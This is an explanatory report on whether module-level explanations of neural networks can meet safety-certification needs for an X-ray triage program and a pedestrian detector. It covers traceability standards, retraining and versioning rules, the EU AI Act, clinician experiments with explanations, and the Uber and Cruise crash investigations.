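The pedestrian detector's chain starts the same way, for example with the requirement to detect people at dusk. The engineer should then refine this into requirements precise enough for a programmer to code without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this is generally impossible for the tasks people give to neural networks. If engineers could break down "recognise a pedestrian" into requirements that precise, they could program the task directly.

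A neuron that helps to detect people at dusk probably also helps to detect them at noon, in rain and on bicycles, so an engineer who wanted to put a comment beside each neuron would not know which requirement to cite. Aircraft engineers have the same problem. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a learned model cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. The paper avoids this problem by considering only low-risk software, for which DO-178C sets no objectives for the most detailed requirements.

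Structural coverage fails in a different way, because a network can get an excellent score whether or not it works. A typical image network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every input, so a single X-ray can exercise nearly all its code, even if the network's weights are random. Researchers have proposed counting the neurons that the tests activate instead, but a high count doesn't show that the neurons responded to the right things.

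Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 survives. They worked from the 2011 edition, which lists 83 methods for software, and weighted the methods for verification and testing by how strongly the standard recommends them:

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers understand the software but have no specification | 50% | 52% |
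| Engineers have a specification but do not understand the software | 26% | 97% |

An accurate module-level explanation would help with the second row, since engineers could inspect a network they understood. But without a specification, they still couldn't use about half the methods.

### The whole network as one unit

Developers can avoid the problem by not dividing the network. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of safety research for the car industry, assumes that a deep network will count as one software unit under ISO 26262, and that code inspection and structural coverage will need special treatment.

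*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case on this basis for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method with six stages, from defining the scope to deploying the model. The method produces 34 pieces of evidence covering the requirements, data, training and tests. The model does not explain its outputs, but Borg and colleagues consider the evidence sufficient, although only for a deliberately minimal operational design domain.

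Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing the missing detailed requirements with everything the training software needs to produce the network. That means the training data, the architecture and the learning configuration, which includes the measure of error, the random seed and the versions of the software and hardware. For the dusk requirement, an auditor could then follow this chain:

| Conventional software | Pedestrian detector |
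|---|---|
| Detailed requirement | The part of the training data that shows people at dusk |
| Design | Architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Code for the architecture, plus the weights from a numbered training run |
| Unit test | Miss rate on separate images of people at dusk |

In the first row, a requirement that says only "urban streets" is too broad, because every image in the data set meets it and the link doesn't justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore suggest dividing the domain into categories, such as roundabouts and one-way streets, and linking each image to a category. An engineer can then see which categories have few images or none.

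Aravantinos and Diehl also want developers to record why they changed the design. Developers mostly find a good network by trial and error, so the only justification for a version may be that it scored better than the previous one. Each version would therefore link to the previous version and its score. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by submitting only the last version and calling it the first. A supplier might also refuse to hand over a history that reveals its trade secrets.

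The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper. One reviewer, whose comments they attached, liked linking versions to scores but objected that links from requirements to training data give no confidence that the trained network meets the requirements. The objection is fair, because a folder of dusk images shows that the developer thought about dusk, but only testing can show whether the network learned anything from the images.

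### Could a module serve as a unit?

Taken literally, the definitions in IEC 62304 would allow a group of neurons to count as a software unit, because the group is an identifiable part of a program and the manufacturer chooses where to stop dividing. But a useful unit also needs a specification, an interface, limited interference from other parts, and its own test.

The description of a discovered module records what the module does, whereas a specification states what it should do. Johner Institute warns that IEC 62304 does not accept an entirely retrospective description of units. Aravantinos and Diehl see less of a problem with timing, because some standards do not fix the order in which engineers produce documents, provided the final set is consistent. A manufacturer might therefore describe a module after training and adopt the description as a requirement for later versions, but it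 would still have to connect that requirement to a hazard. A radiologist can say that the flag for a collapsed lung must not depend on a chest drain, but has no reason to insist that 20 particular neurons detect the edge of the lung, because a network that recognised collapsed lungs in another way might be just as safe.

The interface is harder. The braking function has three inputs and one output. Suppose a module consists of 20 neurons in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, each connected to every neuron in the layers before and after. The module then has this many connections to the rest of the network:

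20 × 1,000 + 20 × 1,000 = 40,000

An engineer could list every connection but could not say what a correct signal on each would be. OpenAI's sparse language models, whose neurons keep only a few connections each, come much closer to having a usable interface.

ISO 26262 has an annex on freedom from interference, which covers problems such as one program overwriting another's memory. Modules inside a network constantly interfere with one another. They may share neurons, and in Motzkus and Bernhard's driving model the unit for "car ahead" also influenced the traffic-light score. Retraining normally adjusts all the weights together, so an engineer who retrains the X-ray network to stop it relying on drains may also change how it detects the edge of the lung.

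Discovered modules are most useful for testing. An engineer can swap a module's activity between two images and compare the result with a prediction. ISO 26262 also includes fault injection, in which engineers break something on purpose, among its methods for unit testing. Salay and Czarnecki suggest randomly altering a network's weights, and switching off a known module would be a more precise version of this. However, there is no specification, so the predicted result comes from the explanation. A pass therefore shows that the explanation is right, but not that the module does what safety requires.

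A discovered module thus falls well short of a unit, but describing modules could still help with the other purpose of traceability, finding functions that no requirement justifies. A group of neurons that responds to a hospital's lettering in the images is equivalent to code that no requirement calls for. Links to data sets and training runs cannot reveal it, because the lettering was in the training images. Salay and Czarnecki want developers to show that every feature the model uses has a causal connection to the right answer, and to check why each test passed or failed. They count a pass for the wrong reason as a form of unintended function. They also point out that an engineer can recognise bad logic in a pedestrian detector without a specification, because everyone knows well what people look like.

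Premise 3 therefore holds for part of traceability. With an accurate explanation, an auditor could trace a suspicious part of the network back to a missing requirement, but could not show that every requirement has a part that meets it. Even tracing a part back to a missing requirement needs a far more complete explanation than researchers can produce now. Bouzid and colleagues obtained good descriptions for fewer than 2% of their radiology units, and an auditor would need to know what the rest were for.

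### Separate blocks and end-to-end networks

Developers have more control over the units if they divide the work before training, for example into separate blocks for detection and planning. An auditor can then trace the dusk requirement to the detector and ignore the planner. But the blocks aren't fully independent, because engineers may have tuned the planner to a particular detector's errors. After changing one block, they also have to test the blocks together.

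Salay and Czarnecki describe a way to divide the detector itself. A conventional program handles the cases that engineers can specify and passes the rest to a trained network. The programmed part then has ordinary traceability, but the hardest cases are likely to end up in the network.

Naming the modules on an architecture diagram is not enough for traceability. The detector that Borg and colleagues used has a "backbone" that extracts features from the image, a "neck" that combines them at different sizes, and a "head" that outputs boxes around people. A developer can find each part in the code and describe the numbers that pass between them. But the parts work as a single network, and nobody can say what the neck's correct output would be for an image of a woman pushing a pram.

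An end-to-end driving network has no separate detector, so the smallest unit with a specification is the entire driving function. Discovered modules would be most useful in this kind of network, because the auditor has nothing else to follow. They would also be hardest to check, because the network produces no list of pedestrians to compare them with.

### A retrained network is a new version

Manufacturers retrain networks to fix weaknesses or adapt them to new equipment. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can seek permission for some of these changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

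*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the three parts of a plan: a list of specific changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. A traceability table links every change to the methods that support it. For example, the maker of the X-ray software might plan to retrain its network for portable X-ray machines. The protocol would specify the new data, the retraining procedure, the sensitivity the new version must reach, and checks that performance on other machines had not dropped. If the new version did not meet the criteria, the maker would probably need a new application to release it.

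Versions also matter legally. According to Al-Faruque (2024), in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*, a competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version from before any planned changes. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs vehicle software updates in countries that apply it, and comes from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates. For each one, it must record the update's purpose, the vehicle functions the update may affect, whether any of those functions are type-approved, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. It must also determine whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle. The software company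 itemis explains that an identification number links the approved functions to their software, and that the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which versions the number covers.

According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a UN working document on AI in vehicles, regulated safety systems do not learn while on the road, and retraining produces a new version that the manufacturer must verify, validate and assess again before releasing it under Regulation No. 156.

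Engineers can easily tell what a change to the braking function may affect. If a programmer changes the threshold from 1.5 to 1.6 seconds, the links lead to one requirement and four tests. But retraining the pedestrian detector on more images of wheelchairs can change nearly every weight, so a cautious engineer would assume that it may affect everything the detector does. A module-level explanation could narrow this down only if the retrained detector still had the same modules.

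### Whether modules survive

A manufacturer can keep some module-level explanations valid after retraining by freezing part of the network. The FDA expects the retraining protocol to state which parts of the model may change. If the manufacturer freezes the early layers and retrains only the later ones, the frozen modules will compute exactly what they did before, and analysts need to re-examine only how the later layers use them. However, retraining cannot correct a fault in the frozen layers.

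When all the weights can change, the evidence on whether explanations stay accurate is mixed and comes mostly from language models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) found that a Llama model used largely the same circuit to track which object is in which box after other developers had trained it further, including on arithmetic. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the original training of several models and found that the overall algorithm stayed the same, but different attention heads carried it out at different times. A description such as "the network looks for the edge of the lung" might therefore stay accurate longer than one that names the neurons responsible, which is the kind traceability needs.

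Developers also compress networks to fit a vehicle's chips, by removing weights or storing them less precisely. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that compression can leave an image network's overall accuracy almost unchanged while altering its answers on a small set of unusual images. The study did not examine modules, but a manufacturer should not assume that an explanation of the full-sized detector still applies to the compressed one in the car.

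Starting the analysis again after each update would be expensive. The earlier estimate for naming 16,384 units by hand was 455 hours of a radiologist's time. With four updates a year, the total would be:

4 × 455 = 1,820 hours

That is roughly one radiologist's full-time job. Checking old claims takes much less work. If the manufacturer had 40 claims about particular modules and tested each on 238 pairs of images, it would need 9,520 swaps, which a computer could finish in an hour or two.

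A failed check would be hard to interpret, though, because the function may have moved to other neurons. This gives the manufacturer a reason to keep such checks out of its change control plan. If the plan listed them as acceptance criteria, a harmless move of the function could force a new application even if the network still detected collapsed lungs as well as before. Using the same check as an internal alarm would add little work and would help engineers decide where to look first.

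## What explanations clinicians, patients and accident investigators need

An auditor can spend weeks tracing a requirement through a manufacturer's files. A radiologist has seconds to look at an explanation, most patients have no technical training, and a crash investigator starts work after the harm is done. A module-level explanation could be useless to one of these people and valuable to another, so premise 3 needs a separate test for each.

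### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an explanation than any other law that applies to either product. Article 13 requires a high-risk AI system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, which for the X-ray software means the hospital. The manufacturer must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and risks and, where applicable, describe features that help explain its output.

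If a program has no such features, the manufacturer has nothing to describe. A hospital can arguably interpret the tag "critical" well enough if the instructions state that the program flags 97% of collapsed lungs and that most flags are false alarms where the condition is rare. Article 13 does not mention the parts of a network.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output with whatever tools are available, and override it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

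Article 86 gives a person whom a decision significantly affects the right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. The X-ray software is high-risk on a separate ground, as a medical device that needs a notified body's certificate. The nearest entry in Annex III is for systems that triage patients in emergency healthcare. A program that only reorders a radiologist's reading list probably falls outside that entry, though a lawyer could argue otherwise.

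None of the three articles applies directly to the pedestrian detector. Annex I of the Act divides regulated products into two sections. Medical devices are in Section A, where the full set of high-risk duties applies, and vehicles are in Section B, where manufacturers follow the rules for their own industry. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept this division when it amended the Act in July 2026, but moved machinery into Section B.

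The amendment also changed the dates:

| Article | X-ray software | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (instructions and interpretable output) | From 2 August 2028 | Does not apply directly |
| 14 (human oversight) | From 2 August 2028 | Does not apply directly |
| 86 (individual's right to an explanation) | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |

The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out. Article 86 is in a different chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Chapter III and does not apply until 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether anybody can use the Article 86 right before then.

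Articles 13 and 14 will still not apply to many X-ray programs in 2028. A manufacturer can keep selling a program that is already on the EU market without meeting the new duties, as long as the program's design does not change significantly. A manufacturer that retrained the network to remove a shortcut might lose this exemption, which could discourage it from fixing the problem. The European Commission must also specify by August 2027 where medical device law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit several of the Act's duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14.

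The two articles may never apply directly to medical devices. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would move medical devices to Section B of the list of product laws in Annex I, so that the AI Act would apply to them only to a limited extent. Another law firm, Gleiss Lutz, reports that Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to leave this move out of the July amendment. It adds that under the proposal the Commission would still have to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for devices.

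The proposal is still under consideration. Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's text in a vote on 3 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

### Experiments with clinicians

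Articles 13 and 14 are based on the assumption that people oversee a system better when they can interpret its output. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians the same cases with and without explanations.

The best-known experiment is by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Six of the cases included a prediction from an AI model. Half of these predictions came from a standard model and half from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose 226 of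 the clinicians to also receive heatmaps with the predictions.

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The AI changed their accuracy as follows:

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have revealed that the model was biased. But they recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, and the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2, so the true effect could be zero.

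These figures also allow an estimate of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a share f of the predictions are biased, the AI with heatmaps does more good than harm as long as:

4.4 × (1 − f) > 9.1 × f

This holds when f is below about 33% with heatmaps, or about 20% without them. The difference between the two limits may not reflect a real benefit from heatmaps, because it comes from differences in accuracy that may be due to chance.

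*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for an AI's advice in an experiment with 220 physicians, most of them radiologists. Some saw the important area marked on the chest X-ray, and others saw similar X-rays from earlier cases. When the advice was right, the physicians who saw the marked area were right 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw similar cases. When the advice was wrong, the marked area didn't help physicians reject it. Those who saw it were right 23.6% of the time, against 26.1% for those who saw similar cases.

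Newer experiments fit this pattern. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked a small group of sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with a model's prediction. Adding an explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant improvement, and some sonographers did worse with the explanation than without it.

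In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much explanations change doctors' decisions. Sixty-three doctors decided how much blood to order before operations, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their orders. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, they scored 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 when it came with a chart of the most influential inputs, and 0.73 when it came with the chart and a written clinical explanation. The study measured acceptance rather than correct decisions, so it provides little evidence about whether doctors should follow the advice.

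### The case against explaining single decisions

Two papers from 2021 gave reasons to expect results like these. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that an explanation leaves the hardest step, interpreting it, to the user. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung on an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia. The doctor has to guess whether the model responded to the cloudy patch there, the outline of the heart or something invisible to people, and will naturally assume that it responded to what a doctor would have noticed. If the highlighted area looks sensible, the doctor trusts the output more, even though the heatmap does not show that the model's reasoning was sound.

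They recommend thorough testing, including at hospitals that supplied no training data, as the better way to justify trust in a particular output. They think explanations of how a model behaves in general can help developers and auditors find faults, but they object to giving a doctor an explanation of one patient's result as reassurance.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues point out that developers typically train an opaque model and then use a second, simpler method to approximate its outputs. This method gives plausible explanations, but they do not necessarily reflect how the opaque model reached its outputs. Two nearly identical patients can also receive quite different explanations. Babic and colleagues therefore think regulators should not insist on such explanations and should look instead at evidence of safety and effectiveness, such as clinical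 trials.

One reply is that developers should use models simple enough to understand without a second method to explain them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued for this in 2019, and Babic and colleagues agree that such models avoid their objection. But simple models are harder to build for images. Another reply is that test results are averages. A radiologist who knows that the software misses 3% of collapsed lungs still does not know whether it has missed one in a particular patient. Some clue about the individual case might help in principle, but the experiments suggest that current explanations rarely provide one.

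*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes five points at which the makers and users of health software in England could add explanations to the safety documents they already have to write. For example, a ranking of the most influential inputs would go into the hazard log, which lists what could go wrong. After release, the manufacturer would watch for changes in the explanations as a sign that the model was drifting.

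Both uses concern the model's general behaviour, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations for that purpose. But Gigiu would also count explanations of single cases as evidence of safety if they match what clinicians expect, an inference Ghassemi and colleagues warn against. The only demonstration is a simulated warning system for sepsis, so there is no evidence yet that the extra documents would prevent harm.

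### Would module-level explanations do better?

Nearly all of this research is about explanations that use heatmaps, rankings of inputs or similar cases, and some of the criticism would not apply to an accurate module-level explanation. Such an explanation would describe what the network computes, so it would avoid Babic and colleagues' complaint about plausible stories. It could also name a feature, such as a chest drain, that a heatmap only highlights, so the radiologist would have less to guess.

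The closest experiment to a test of module-level explanations is in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). Its model named the features that suggested skin cancer, in dermatologists' terms, and showed where they were on the image. The 116 clinicians averaged 66.2% accuracy without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 73.2% when it also gave an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation could be due to chance, although the clinicians felt more confident with it. Dermatologists had taught the model these features, so they were not modules that researchers discovered inside an ordinary network. Still, the result suggests that naming features in a doctor's own vocabulary may not be enough to improve diagnosis.

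No published trial appears to have given clinicians a module-level explanation. Researchers could usefully test one by training an X-ray network to rely on chest drains as a shortcut, telling half the radiologists when a flag depended on a drain, and counting how many wrong flags each group rejected.

When triage software makes its dangerous error, missing a collapsed lung, the radiologist sees only the tag "routine". Better explanations would not solve this further problem. Learning that the module for lung edges was inactive adds almost nothing to the tag. A useful explanation would have to show that the module was inactive for a bad reason, such as poor exposure, and a simple check of image quality might do the same. The software also exists to save minutes, so the radiologist cannot spend many of them reading even a correct explanation.

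Premise 3 currently has little support for clinicians. Module-level explanations are more promising as an indirect help to them. If such an explanation led engineers to discover the chest-drain shortcut, the manufacturer could warn in the instructions that the program misses more collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. Article 13 would require such a warning once the manufacturer knew about the weakness.

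### What a patient can use

Suppose a man's collapsed lung went untreated for four hours because software tagged his X-ray "routine". He would probably want to know whether the software caused the delay, whether anybody checked its result, and what he can do about it. A usable answer might be that the software left his X-ray in the ordinary queue and a radiologist read it four hours later. It would also include the software's miss rate, which is about three in 100 collapsed lungs and higher for small ones, and explain that he can ask the hospital to review what happened.

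None of this requires explaining the network's parts. The hospital could also tell him that units 212, 4,087 and 9,331 were inactive, but he could not check or dispute this, or use it to tell whether anyone had treated him badly. Even if the units had good names, the list would leave out the human decisions that matter to him, such as who chose to accept a 3% miss rate and why the queue was four hours long. The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA similarly recommend sharing a model's logic only if people can easily understand it.

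The Court of Justice of the European Union took the same view in a case about credit, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

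The ruling would not cover the X-ray software as long as a specialist reads every image. But a patient could still use the kind of answer the court suggested, such as "the program would probably have flagged your X-ray if you had been standing rather than lying down." Engineers can find this out by testing the program on X-rays taken in both positions. A module-level explanation might help them choose which comparison to try.

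A patient who sues may not need an explanation of the network either. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, a court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The directive gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption and may want a good module-level explanation to do so.

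### Two crashes and their logs

Crash investigators have more time than clinicians and more expertise than most patients, and they need to explain only one event. Their two best-known automated-vehicle cases show what they can learn from the records of separate blocks of software.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. It reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's records:

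| Seconds before impact | What the system recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies it as "other" and treats it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classifies it as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classifies it as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Classifies it as a bicycle fully in the car's path, too late to steer around it |
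| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow down |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 19.7 metres per second. At 5.6 seconds it was therefore about 110 metres away. With the half-second reaction and the braking used in the earlier pedestrian example, it needed:

19.7 × 0.5 + 19.7² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 42 metres

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the system failed after that. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once it recognised an emergency, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added so that false alarms would not cause hard braking.

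Engineers had written these rules deliberately, and investigators could find them in the design. A perfect explanation of the learned classifier would not have revealed any of the three. It also would not have revealed that the safety driver was looking at a phone instead of the road, which the NTSB named as the probable cause. The board also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures.

The second crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of an automated vehicle belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise vehicle braked but still ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

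In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise identified the collision detection subsystem as responsible because it had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The vehicle was supposed to pull out of traffic after a side collision, but stay where it was after running someone over. Cruise updated the software in 950 vehicles. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, also found that a side camera had shown the woman's legs, but that the system had neither classified nor tracked her after the impact.

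The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The department said Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the vehicle dragged the woman. Cruise disputed the department's account. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Investigators need the complete recording before any explanation of the software can help them.

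### An end-to-end network after a crash

An end-to-end network might produce none of the entries in the Tempe table, so investigators could not use them to tell whether it had failed to detect Herzberg or had detected her and misjudged her movement. They need to know which, because better training images might fix a detection failure but not a misjudgment of movement. This difficulty underlies Japan's concern about finding the root cause of accidents.

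If the vehicle had saved its exact inputs, however, the investigators could rerun the same version of the network on them as often as they liked. They could add a crosswalk to the images, or remove the bicycle, and see whether the car would have braked. Such experiments need access to the network but no understanding of its parts, and they might have been enough to show that the car handled people differently away from crosswalks.

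Saving the exact inputs is demanding. Suppose a vehicle has eight cameras, each of which produces 30 images a second with 2 million pixels and 3 bytes per pixel:

8 × 30 × 2,000,000 × 3 = 1.44 billion bytes per second

Thirty seconds of uncompressed video would take up about 43 gigabytes. Compressed video is far smaller, but it differs slightly from what the network received, and a small difference can change the output.

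With a good recording, module-level analysis could replace some of the missing log. Researchers could plot when the pattern of activity that represents a person appeared. If it was strong from five seconds before the impact, they could copy in activity from a similar scene in which the car braked, one part of the network at a time, and see which copied part triggered braking. This would locate the fault between detecting the person and the command to brake.

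Current methods are not reliable enough for investigators to base a finding on a module-level explanation alone, as Gagvani and colleagues' weak results on braking suggest. But an investigator can tolerate more uncertainty than an assessor can, because the explanation has to cover only one crash instead of every street the car might drive on. Other analysts can also repeat each intervention on the same recording, which gives them a good chance of noticing if the explanation suggests the wrong cause.

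Premise 3 is therefore strongest for investigators. They start with a known failure, so they can use an incomplete explanation to decide what to test next.

### Vehicles that are explainable by design

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation with 69 member countries, recommends in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that authorities steer companies towards models that are "explainable and interpretable by design", instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. One of its main reasons is that investigators could then discover and document what went wrong in a crash, and other companies could learn from it, as airlines do after accidents. The report draws on an expert meeting in January 2023.

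The report reproduces an example from Rudin that shows why a heatmap would not meet this demand. When a model is given a photograph of a husky, the heatmaps for the unrelated answers "husky" and "flute" highlight almost the same part of the picture.

The International Transport Forum reports the experts' view that explainable models need not be less accurate, but it offers no measurements from driving, and sparse networks do lose some accuracy unless they are larger. The report also does not specify what a company would have to build. A vehicle with separate blocks might qualify, and so might one that records a reason for each decision, even if the reason is wrong.

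A practical compromise is to train an end-to-end network both to choose a path and to list the people and vehicles it detects. Investigators would get a log much like Uber's. But the path might not depend on the list, so a car could record "pedestrian" and still follow a path that ignores the pedestrian. Researchers could test for this before the vehicle goes on sale by changing the network activity that represents the pedestrian and checking that both the list and the path change.

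Somebody outside the company would need access to the network to repeat such a test after a crash. The International Transport Forum recognises that this could expose trade secrets, and suggests that an independent regulator or another third party could run the investigation and release only what others need to know for safety. It also warns that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, so authorities would have to train or hire their own.
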